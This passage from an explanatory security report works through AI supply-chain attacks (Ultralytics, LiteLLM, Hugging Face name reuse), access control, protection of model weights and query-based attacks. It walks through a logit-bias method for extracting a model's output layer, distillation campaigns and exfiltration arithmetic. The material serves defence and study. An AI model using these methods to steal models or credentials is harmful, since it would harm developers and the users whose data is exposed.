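Ultralytics is a Python library for recognising objects in images. An insurer might use it on photos of damaged cars. Between 4 and 7 December 2024, an attacker published four malicious versions on PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install packages. These versions installed a program that used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency.

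The attacker used a previously reported flaw to get in through the automated build on GitHub, according to Vumetric's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024). PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that the attacker then tampered with the build cache, a store of files that the build reuses to save time, so malicious code entered the package during assembly. For the second round of releases, the attacker used a publishing password that the project probably no longer needed but had never revoked.

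Users discovered the attack on the Ultralytics library. One noticed that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and another reported a processor running at 100% (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*). The malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours, according to *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024). The library had almost 60 million total downloads, but that figure doesn't show how many people installed a malicious version. Cryptocurrency mining slows a computer noticeably, so a program that quietly copied passwords might have gone undetected for longer.

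#### LiteLLM, March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM targeted passwords. LiteLLM is a package that lets a program call many companies' models through one interface, and developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week.

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a scanner its build pipeline used to look for known weaknesses in software. According to Akamai, a misconfigured workflow had let the attackers steal an access token from the Trivy project about three weeks before Trivy's compromise became known on 19 March. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy through several other software projects. An AI bill of materials for LiteLLM would probably not have revealed the danger, because Trivy was a build tool and not a component of the finished package.

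On 24 March, the attackers published LiteLLM version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Coopersmith (2026) warned other developers that day, in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, that version 1.82.8 contained a file that ran every time Python started. A program didn't have to use LiteLLM to trigger it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the malware collected, including cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys stored in a program's settings. The malware sent them to an address that resembled the project's own.

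Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that researchers at the company FutureSearch found the malware at 11:48 because a bug in its code made it start copies of itself until their system crashed.

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more plausible, since 40 minutes would have ended at 11:19, before FutureSearch noticed anything. The malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads before PyPI quarantined them. The number of affected organisations is certainly lower, because automated builds download the same package repeatedly.

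PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it specified exact versions. If the insurer's build had fetched the newest version that morning, the attackers could have obtained the key to its payment software. The assistant's €500 limit would not have stopped them if the payment software enforced it only for the assistant.

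#### Model names that anyone could register

Software that downloads a model by name can receive a different model without anyone breaking in. Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated this in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), their work for the security company Palo Alto Networks. Hugging Face identifies a model by the publisher's name and the model's name, as in their invented example "DentalAI/toothfAIry". If DentalAI deletes its account, anyone can register the publisher's name again and upload a malicious model at the old address.

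The danger is harder to notice after a supplier is acquired. If another company buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so customers' software keeps working and nobody updates the address. Once an attacker registers the old account name, the redirect stops and the software fetches the attacker's model.

The researchers found such abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They registered one from each and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their machine. When they deployed the models, the code ran on both platforms. It reached only an isolated container on Google's platform, but on Microsoft's it had the permissions of the machine that served the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names available for registration.

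The researchers did this as a demonstration and removed their code afterwards. They reported the problem in February 2025, and Google has scanned for abandoned models every day since. The general weakness remained when the researchers published their findings that September.

### Accepting a component

The insurer can control what enters its own systems and when, even though it can't prevent attacks on its suppliers. It puts every new model through six steps. The hours are invented.

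| Step | Hours | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the exact version and its hash | 1 | A file that changes after acceptance | A file that was malicious from the start |
| Verify the signature and build record | 2 | A replacement from someone without the publisher's key | An attack inside the publisher's own build |
| Load it in isolation | 4 | Code that acts as soon as the file opens | Code that waits, or behaves well during tests |
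| Test it | 16 | Poor or unexpected performance | A backdoor with an unknown trigger |
| Approve it | 1 | A component that nobody needs or will maintain | Anything the earlier steps missed |
| Keep an internal copy | 1 | Deletion or replacement at the source | Fixes and warnings published later |

#### Pinning and waiting

Pinning means telling the software to fetch one exact version and to reject any file whose hash differs. For a Hugging Face model, engineers specify the name and a commit, which identifies a fixed snapshot. For Python packages, they use a lock file. According to PyPI, a list of version numbers isn't enough because it contains no hashes. The lock file must also cover the packages that other packages install, since someone who had never heard of LiteLLM could have received it that way.

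Pinning protects the insurer only if the pinned version is clean, so the insurer should also wait before accepting a new one. PyPI describes settings that ignore any package less than three days old. A three-day wait would have kept out the LiteLLM releases and those of Telnyx, another package that the same attackers compromised that week. PyPI quarantined Telnyx after 3 hours and 42 minutes. The wait also delays urgent security fixes, so the head of IT needs the authority to approve one immediately and a tool that reports known weaknesses in the versions already in use.

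#### Signatures and build records

OpenSSF Model Signing, a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, lets a publisher sign the hashes of all the files in a model together, which reveals missing files as well as altered ones. The insurer has to know in advance which signer to expect, since an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key. If the publisher doesn't sign its models, as many don't, the insurer can only record the hash of what it downloaded.

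A build record describes how a package was built, including the source code and build service used. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that sets increasingly strict requirements for builds and their records. At its strictest build level, one build must not be able to tamper with another's cache, the method the attacker used to alter Ultralytics.

In the Ultralytics case, checking such records would not have stopped the first malicious releases, which had valid records because they came from the project's real build. Investigators did use the records to narrow their search to the source code or the build. The later releases, published with the old password, had no records. An installer that required records could have refused them, though PyPI said that tools had yet to adopt such checks.

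#### Isolation, tests and the internal copy

The insurer opens each new model on a separate machine that has no internet connection and stores no passwords or customer data. Engineers log any attempt to contact an outside address or read files unrelated to the model, then erase the machine. If a model exists only as a pickle file, they can convert it to safetensors before erasing the machine and keep only the converted file.

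A restricted loader adds protection, but some harmless models won't load with it. Qin and colleagues cite an evaluation in which one such loader, PickleBall, refused 51 of 252 harmless models. An engineer with a deadline may be tempted to switch the restriction off, so the plan should require a second person to approve any exception.

Testing takes longest because the insurer has to check both whether the model is good enough and whether it behaves suspiciously. The insurer runs its fixed set of claims through the base model and checks whether the answers change when unusual phrases are added. The head of IT then signs the approval, after which the build system can fetch the component only from the insurer's own storage.

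Storing a 16-gigabyte private copy costs €0.32 a month, at €0.02 per gigabyte. The larger burden is checking every month whether the publisher has issued a correction, because a private copy does not receive corrections automatically.

The insurer expects to accept two models a year, at 25 hours each, and a monthly batch of package updates, at 8 hours a batch. At €80 an hour, this costs:

(2 × 25 + 12 × 8) × €80 = €11,680

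The team estimates that the procedure would cut the annual probability of a compromised component from 8% to 3%, which would reduce expected losses by €25,000 a year, to €15,000. The 3% is a guess, but the procedure pays for itself if it lowers the probability by at least 2.4 percentage points.

### What to settle in the contract

A model that is free to download usually comes with a licence that disclaims any warranty, so its publisher has no duty to repair it or report a break-in. The insurer has to do that work itself or pay someone else to do it. It can negotiate terms with a cloud provider or the supplier of a hosted model. OWASP advises organisations to make sure their AI suppliers apply appropriate controls, and ISO/IEC 42001's control on suppliers, A.10.3, gives the insurer a reason to put its requirements in writing.

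| Matter | What the insurer should ask for | What it can do if the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | A list of what each side updates, with deadlines for serious flaws | Assume that it must patch everything it can log in to |
| Incidents | A report within 24 hours of a confirmed break-in, including one that exposes only keys or software | Follow the provider's public notices and replace keys on a schedule |
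| Model changes | A fixed version, with 30 days' notice before any change | Run the same 200 test invoices every week and compare the translations |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice and the return of stored data | Keep a second supplier or a manual procedure ready |
| Use of customer data | No training on the insurer's data, and deletion after a stated period | Remove names and policy numbers first, or choose another service |
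| Evidence | The latest independent security assessment and the dates for fixing its findings | Rely on certificates and record what they leave out |

The clause on model changes is easy to overlook. A provider can replace a hosted model while keeping its name, and the insurer's software will keep running. If the new version translates "repair estimate" as "repair invoice", the assistant may pay for work that no garage has done. There would have been no attack on either side, so an incident clause would not cover the loss.

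Deadlines for reporting incidents also need care. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already requires a supplier that handles personal data on the insurer's behalf to report a breach of that data without undue delay. A stolen publishing password may expose no personal data, but the insurer still needs to know about it within hours.

#### What a small buyer can expect

A large provider is unlikely to rewrite its standard contract for a company of 400 people, so the insurer has a better chance if it asks for what the provider already produces. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes, with deadlines for fixing any problems found. A provider that follows these guidelines has a report to share, so a refusal to show even a summary is informative.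 The guidelines mention sharing findings with senior management and compliance teams, so customers may have to ask for them.

Financial regulation gives the insurer more leverage than most buyers have. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to most insurers since January 2025, requires certain terms in their contracts for technology services, including help during incidents, the return of data and rights to end the contract. Contracts for services that support critical or important functions must also include audit rights and an exit plan. Providers that want insurers as customers often have a standard addendum with these terms, and the insurer should ask for it before drafting its own.

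Some risk will remain whatever the contract contains. The insurer can't inspect a hosted model's weights, see who has access to them or confirm that the provider has kept its promise not to train on the invoices. Compensation may cover little of a loss. Suppose the translation service costs €30,000 a year and the contract limits the provider's liability to one year's fees. The insurer could then recover at most €30,000 of a €500,000 loss, and only if it could show that the provider was responsible. The register should show the remaining €470,000 next to the supplier's name, so that the manager who accepts the residual risk sees it.

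## Access control and the theft of model weights

Even if the insurer rejects every malicious package, someone who logs in with a valid password could still steal its data. The plan therefore has to state who may read or change each part of the two AI systems. In the table below, "prompts" means system prompts.

| Who | Training data | Weights | Pipeline | Prompts | Logs | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
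| Data scientists | Read, with names removed | Query through a test service; no download | Propose changes to training scripts | Read | Test logs only | None |
| Engineers | None | None | Change, after a colleague's review | Propose changes | Technical logs without customers' messages | Start an approved release |
| Claims staff | Correct labels on claims they handle | None | None | Head of claims approves the wording | Conversations about claims they handle | Duty manager can switch off payments |
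| Service accounts | Training job reads the current batch | Training job writes a new version; assistant reads one version | Build job runs approved code | Assistant reads | Add entries, never change them | Release job installs signed versions |
| Contractors | Invented examples only | None | One code folder, until the contract ends | None | None | None |
| Cloud provider | Encrypted files | Encrypted files, but possibly readable in memory | Runs the machines | Encrypted files, but possibly readable in memory | Encrypted files | Can stop or restart machines |

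The training job logs in with its own service account, which is an account for a program, so a data scientist can start a training run without being able to copy the claims or the resulting weights. The data scientist then tests the new model through a service that returns answers instead of files.

### Keeping access narrow

Least privilege means giving each person, service or agent only the access its task needs. NIST applies this rule to programs as well as people in its outline for the predictive AI overlay. It suggests separate identities for training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents, and service accounts that can reach only specific datasets, model files and computing resources. If the insurer's training job and its assistant shared one account, an attacker who took over the assistant could read all 40,000 past claims, and the logs wouldn't show which program had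 read them.

Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. An employee who could relabel claims, retrain the fraud classifier and release the new version could arrange for a friend's false claims to pass. In the table, claims staff correct the labels, data scientists prepare the training and engineers release the result. The insurer has only a few people in each role, so the plan must also specify who covers for whom during holidays and which two roles one person may never hold at the same time.

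A few actions need approval from two people whatever their roles. For the insurer, these are exporting weights, raising the payment limit and making someone an administrator. The software has to block the action until the second person agrees, because a rule in a handbook won't stop a dishonest employee. Two colleagues who approve each other's requests every day may stop reading them or collude. NIST's general catalogue of controls suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. It also warns about delay in emergencies, so the insurer lets one manager switch off payments but requires two to switch them on again.

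Credentials, such as passwords and keys, should expire quickly. The attacker who compromised Ultralytics published the second round of malicious releases with a password that the project had never revoked. The insurer's training job runs about three hours a month, so it can request a credential that expires after four hours. A thief could use a stolen permanent key at any time. Malware that stays on the training machine can still request a new credential for each run, so short lifetimes mainly help against thieves who copy a credential and use it elsewhere.

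People also accumulate access rights as they change roles. A claims handler who joins the data science team may keep the right to change labels, and so hold a combination of rights that separation of duties should prevent. Every three months, the owner of each asset reviews which people and programs have access to it and removes any right that nobody can justify. Employees lose their access on the day they leave, and contractors' accounts expire with the contract. Suppose the first review covers 120 rights, 45 of which nobody has used for three months. Removing most of those 45 will inconvenience very few people and will limit what someone could do with a stolen account.

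### Searching with the asking user's rights

The insurer now wants to add claim files to its retrieval store, which already holds policy terms and handling guides, so that claimants can ask how their own claims are progressing. The search program would then be a serious privacy risk if it used its own account, which can read every file.

Suppose a claimant asks how much she will receive for her broken wrist, and the store contains 300 claims for wrist injuries, only one of them hers. The search selects passages by similarity of meaning, so the five that reach the model may all describe other people's injuries, treatment and settlements, and the model may use any of them in its answer. She hasn't attacked anything, and each part of the system has worked as its developers intended. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with broad rights uses them on behalf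 of someone who doesn't have them.

Telling the model to keep other people's details private is a weak defence, because a language model doesn't follow instructions reliably. The insurer needs to stop the documents from reaching the model at all:

1. The login system establishes who is asking and passes that identity to the search program. The claimant can't change it by typing someone else's name, and neither can the model.
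2. Every passage in the store carries the claim number it belongs to and the groups of people who may read it.
3. The search program first excludes everything that this user may not read, and then ranks what remains.
4. The model receives the highest-ranked passages.

Some retrieval systems rank passages first and then remove those the user isn't allowed to see. This keeps other people's files away from the model, but if the system retrieves only the top five passages and a claimant's own file ranks sixth, it may remove all five and leave her without an answer.

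The store holds copies, so its permissions can go out of date. If the insurer moves a claim to its fraud investigators, the claims system will hide the file from ordinary staff, but the copy in the store may remain visible until the next update. The search program can avoid this by checking permissions in the claims system whenever someone asks a question. Saved answers prepared for one claimant also shouldn't be reused for another.

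The assistant needs the handling guides to answer claimants, so claimants may learn whatever the guides contain. A rule such as "investigate only claims above €300" should therefore stay in the claims software and out of the store.

To test the permission check, the insurer invents two claimants, puts a nonsense phrase in one claimant's file and asks for the phrase while logged in as the other. The test fails if the phrase appears among the passages sent to the model, even if the answer doesn't include it. Engineers should repeat the test after every change to the search program.

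### How often companies lack access controls

IBM's annual study of the cost of data breaches covered 600 organisations, of which 13%, or about 78, reported a breach of AI models or applications. Of those, 97%, or about 76, had no AI access controls in place (IBM, *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications*, 2025).

The 2026 edition covered 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that 21% had a security incident involving an AI model or application, and that 92% of those (about 116 of 126) lacked proper AI access controls, such as role-based access and multifactor authentication. The drop from 97% to 92% is not evidence of improvement, because each edition uses a different sample.

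Across the whole 2026 sample, 40% of organisations applied access controls to AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, about 10 of the 126 organisations with an AI incident had controls (8%), compared with about 231 of the other 476 (49%). The difference is large enough to suggest that access controls help. But organisations that have just had an incident may judge their controls more harshly, and every organisation in the study had suffered some kind of breach, so there is no comparison group without one.

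IBM also has an interest in the result, because it sells identity and encryption products and the report lists identity and access management among the factors most strongly associated with lower breach costs. The Ponemon Institute conducted the research, but IBM paid for it, analysed it and published it. ComplexDiscovery points out that the researchers chose the sample by judgement, that it leans towards organisations with mature security programmes, and that the governance figures are self-reported. The insurer should not use the 92% as a probability in its risk register.

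IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) reports that the most common causes of breaches targeting AI were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins, and wrong cloud settings (27% each). Only 46% of organisations secured the accounts that machines and agents use in AI workflows, according to ComplexDiscovery. These findings give the insurer a reason to check its service accounts and storage settings before it buys anything designed specifically for AI.

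### Five levels of protection for weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, is the usual reference for protecting weights. It defines five security levels, each corresponding to a more capable class of attacker.

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. The researchers interviewed 32 experts and used their views to score how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. They first assigned each security measure to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it counters. They then adjusted the levels with the experts so that one failed control would not expose the weights.

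The table lists the attackers and some example measures. The level 5 measures come from a later draft by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group working out how AI companies could reach that level.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably withstand | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, least privilege, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights only on servers, keys in a management system, monitoring of copies |
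| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, interfaces that make copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing where available |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network without outside connections, shielded rooms, two people present at all times |

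The lower levels have a firmer basis than the higher ones because the experts agreed much more about what weaker attackers can do than about what states can do, whose operations often remain secret. RAND presents its lists as information for security teams, not as a compliance standard, so buyers should ask a supplier that claims to be "SL3 certified" who certified it and against what.

The insurer is an unlikely target for a foreign intelligence agency, so it can aim for SL2. But RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The insurer therefore adopts three measures from SL3. It limits access to the weights to a few people, uses an interface that doesn't allow downloads, and requires two people to approve exports. It doesn't need SL3's regular searches of the premises for intruders and hidden devices.

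#### What AI companies had achieved by late 2026

Frontier AI companies have protection broadly equivalent to SL3 on RAND's scale, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. This is an outside assessment, and companies keep many details of their security secret. If it is accurate, their defences should disrupt criminals and dishonest employees but not a determined state. Google DeepMind has used the same scale in its safety framework, recommending levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do.

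*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for SL5, but it is still a draft, published as version 0.1 in March. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. It aims to enable companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft covers only measures that need years of preparation, such as buildings and specialised chips. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but according to the draft this doesn't imply endorsement.

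In the draft, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Only tested and signed code may run there, so researchers can't log in and type commands. Each enclave occupies a single building. Any operation on the weights requires two people, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet employees well enough to keep out a state's agents, and suggest that governments may have to help.

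RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes SL5 data centres for running trained models and argues that companies can build them now with proven technology. The design uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. The two timetables differ partly because RAND's centres would only run finished models, on fixed software with limited connectivity, whereas the task force also wants to protect training and research, where code changes constantly. RAND recommends its centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

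Official guidance is also at an early stage. In July, NIST (2026) put the task force's overlay and RAND's SL3 work on the agenda of a data centre security workshop. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes NIST's first public draft of SP 800-239, which analyses threats to AI data centres and gaps in their protection.

### What insiders and trusted partners have taken

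In two early leaks of model weights, the developer had chosen to share the files, so better protection of its own network would not have prevented the leak. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and copies appeared on the public internet about a week later. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

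In the best-documented theft by an AI company's own employee, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential documents, but not model weights, to a personal cloud account. The documents described the design of Google's AI chips, the software that lets thousands of chips work together, and a specialised network card. US prosecutors charged him in 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

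*Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. The incident involved no weights or documents. Because the group could use the model but had no copy of it, Anthropic could end the access, which Meta could not do once strangers had downloaded its files.

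Ding's case fits a later finding by RAND, which extended its five levels to algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to build better models. RAND considers these insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread across many people and places. Employees can also memorize an insight, which they can't do with 8 billion weights. A data scientist who leaves the insurer for a competitor is more likely to take the list of signs used by the fraud classifier than a 16-gigabyte file of weights. The access table can restrict who reads that list, but the people who need it will still know it when they leave.

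### Limiting outbound traffic

A thief who has reached the weights still has to get them out. Large files take time to send, so a limit on outgoing data can delay the theft until someone notices it. The time needed is the file's size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. There are eight bits in a byte, so for the assistant's 16 gigabytes at 1 megabit per second:

(16 × 10⁹ × 8) ÷ 10⁶ = 128,000 seconds ≈ 36 hours

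The same calculation gives very different results for other files. The 10-megabyte classifier is an invented example, and the adapter is a hundredth of the assistant's size.

| File | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 20 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud classifier | 10 MB | Under a second | 80 seconds | 67 minutes |
| Adapter from fine-tuning | 160 MB | About a second | 21 minutes | 18 hours |
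| Claims assistant | 16 GB | 2 minutes | 36 hours | 74 days |
| Very large model | 1 TB | 2 hours | 93 days | Almost 13 years |

With a limit of 1 megabit per second, the owner of a one-terabyte model therefore has three months to discover a theft. The insurer has a weekend at most, because a thief who starts at six on Friday evening will have copied the whole assistant before dawn on Sunday. A thief can cut the time to a quarter by first compressing the weights from 16 bits each to four, which somewhat reduces the model's quality.

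The insurer can set a much lower limit because its assistant sends only text. If it holds 2,000 conversations a day and sends 10 kilobytes in each, it averages less than 2 kilobits per second. A limit of 20 kilobits per second leaves room for busy hours, and stealing the full model would take 74 days. The limit still doesn't protect the classifier, which a thief could copy within about an hour. If the insurer fine-tuned its assistant with an adapter, the thief can download the base model from the public repository and needs to steal only the 160-megabyte adapter.

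Thiergart and colleagues rely on the same arithmetic. They want hardware to limit the data leaving each weight enclave, so that the limit holds even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attempted theft. They acknowledge that this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. The limit also makes it harder for companies to train one model across several buildings, because any data above the limit has to travel on encrypted disks.

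A limit is useful only if all the data must pass through it. If the assistant's machine enforces it, an intruder who controls that machine can switch it off, so the insurer should set it in the cloud provider's network. Even then, someone with an administrator's account may be able to copy the whole disk to another customer's account in the same cloud, where the limit doesn't apply. The insurer has to block such copies separately and raise an alarm if anyone tries to make one.

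### Encryption and the attackers it stops

A security plan needs to identify the attackers that encryption of the model weights is meant to stop, because the assurance that "the weights are encrypted", which often appears in these plans, means little without that information. Encryption at rest protects stored files. A hardware security module is a device that stores keys and uses them on request without releasing them. Confidential computing protects data in use by running the program in a part of the processor and memory that the rest of the machine can't read.

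| Measure | Whom it stops | Whom it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest | A thief with a stolen disk, a lost backup or a discarded drive | Anyone using an account that may read the file, because the system decrypts it for them |
| Hardware security module | Someone who wants to copy the main key and decrypt stolen backups later | An intruder who can send requests to the module while still inside the system |
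| Confidential computing | A cloud administrator, or malware in the operating system, trying to read the weights from memory | Malicious code inside the protected program, or a user with permission to export the weights |

Encryption at rest is the cheapest of the three, and many cloud providers switch it on by default. But only 37% of the breached organisations in IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) said they encrypted sensitive data both in storage and in transit. How much encryption protects depends on who controls the keys. If the cloud provider holds both the disks and the keys, encryption protects against someone stealing disks from the data centre but not against the provider's own administrators.

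Decrypting a 16-gigabyte model inside a hardware security module would be slow, so the module usually decrypts only a small key, which the server then uses to decrypt the model. Both that key and the weights are in the server's memory while the assistant runs, so an intruder on the server may be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the assistant in protected memory. When the assistant starts, the processor signs a statement identifying exactly which program is running. The key service checks the statement and releases the key only if the program is the approved one. The program then decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

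Current products leave some gaps. Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which companies use to run AI models, depend on the server's main processor for part of this protection. They add that manufacturers don't claim their hardware can withstand physical attacks. Current systems also don't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract the weights. These gaps are serious for a company that expects a state to attack it. The insurer mainly wants to keep the cloud provider's staff from seeing medical details, and existing products would help with that.

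The insurer should first encrypt the weights at rest, using keys it controls in a service backed by hardware security modules. It can consider confidential computing when it next renews its cloud contract. Neither measure would stop one of its own administrators from exporting the weights through an approved account, so a second person should approve each export.

### What a thief would gain from the insurer's weights

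RAND's study excludes models that are already public, because securing one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. The insurer's base model is public, so a thief would gain only what fine-tuning added. That consists of the insurer's way of answering claimants, which a competitor might find mildly useful, and whatever fragments of the 40,000 claims the model has memorised.

The permission check in the retrieval store can't protect fragments of customers' claims that the model has memorized, because every claimant uses the same weights. While the model stays on the insurer's machines, the insurer can limit the number of questions, log them and block suspicious answers. A thief with a copy can ask millions of questions in private. The thief can also compare the stolen model with the public one to find passages to which the stolen model assigns a much higher probability, some of which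 will come from customers' claims.

The insurer couldn't undo such a theft by changing its passwords. It would also struggle to work out whom to warn, because there is no list of the claims a model has memorised. It might have to treat all 40,000 claimants as affected, which would cost €2,000,000. The register puts the loss of the weights alone at €300,000.

This changes what the insurer can justify spending. The team estimates that the access reviews, the key service and the outbound limit would cost €8,000 a year and halve the probability of weight theft from 2% to 1%. Counting only the weights, that saves:

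(2% − 1%) × €300,000 = €3,000

On that basis the measures aren't worth buying. But they also make it harder for claims to leak, whether from the weights or through a careless service account. Once the claims archive is locked down, the register puts the annual probability of a leak at 2%. If the new measures reduce it to 1.5%, they save another:

(2% − 1.5%) × €2,000,000 = €10,000

The €13,000 total exceeds the cost, and more than three quarters of it comes from protecting the claims. The register then shows an expected annual loss of €30,000 for leaks and €3,000 for stolen weights.

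Old copies of the weights need the same protection as current ones until their disposal date. RAND lists stealing additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among its 38 ways to steal weights, and considers it essential to keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems. If an engineer left last year's version of the assistant on a test machine with a shared password, a thief could steal that version instead of attacking the current one.

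## Copying a model or recovering its training data through queries

An attacker who can't reach the weight file can still query the model and study its answers. A rival can imitate the model's behaviour by training another model on those answers, which is called distillation. Other attackers try to compute some of the model's parameters, which is called exact extraction. Others want information about the people whose records were used to train the model. Limiting the number of queries hampers a rival who needs millions of answers, but it may not protect those people, because a single answer can reveal a claimant's diagnosis.

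### Computing parameters from output scores

Before a language model produces a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It calculates the scores by multiplying a list of internal numbers, the hidden vector, by a large table of weights, the output matrix:

scores = output matrix × hidden vector

The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores. Some LLaMA models, for example, have hidden vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploits this difference.

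Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, a and b. Its output matrix produces the scores a, b, a + b and 2a − b, one for each token. An attacker sends three prompts and sees only the scores.

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| 2 | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

The third list of scores is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt will also give a combination of the first two lists, because the model's hidden vector has only two numbers. The rank is the smallest number of lists that can be combined to give all the others. Here it is two, so the attacker learns the length of the hidden vector from the scores alone.

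The same method works on real models if there are more score lists than numbers in the hidden vector. With Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the rank stopped rising at about 2,048, the hidden vector's true length. Because of rounding errors, real score lists are never exact combinations, so the researchers looked for the point where the remaining differences suddenly became tiny.

Commercial services don't return a score for every token. OpenAI's service returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens through a feature called logit bias. An attacker could push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token, and then subtract the increase. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt.

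Carlini and colleagues recovered the output matrices of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12 in queries. They found the length of the hidden vector in two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the full matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000. They had OpenAI's permission, did not extract the GPT-3.5 matrices, and deleted the data from the attack.

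The attack recovers only one layer, and only up to an unknown transformation. In the toy case, doubling a and halving the weights that multiply it would leave the scores unchanged, so an attacker can't tell from the scores which version is real. The researchers saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers. The attacker therefore learns the model's width, which hints at its size, but doesn't get a working model. OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

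### Imitating a model's behaviour

AI companies often distil their own models by training a smaller, cheaper model on a larger one's answers. A rival who distils someone else's model also gets a working model, whereas exact extraction yields only one layer.

In February 2026, Google and Anthropic described campaigns against their models, and Anthropic later disclosed more. The figures in the table are the companies' own claims. They come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a letter to US senators described in Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026), and a September report summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

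| Claim | Accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | No company named | Over 100,000 prompts | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies | Weeks to months |
| | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | | |
| | MiniMax | Over 13 million | | |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 | April to June |
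| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 | May to July |
| | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | May to July |
| | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | Not given | 14 days in July |
| | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | June to July |

The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. They are also hard to reconcile, since the later report has five times as many exchanges from a seventh as many accounts. The later report's 3,500 accounts may be only those that used one fixed prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic used that shared prompt to attribute the traffic to a single coordinated effort.

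#### How good the evidence is

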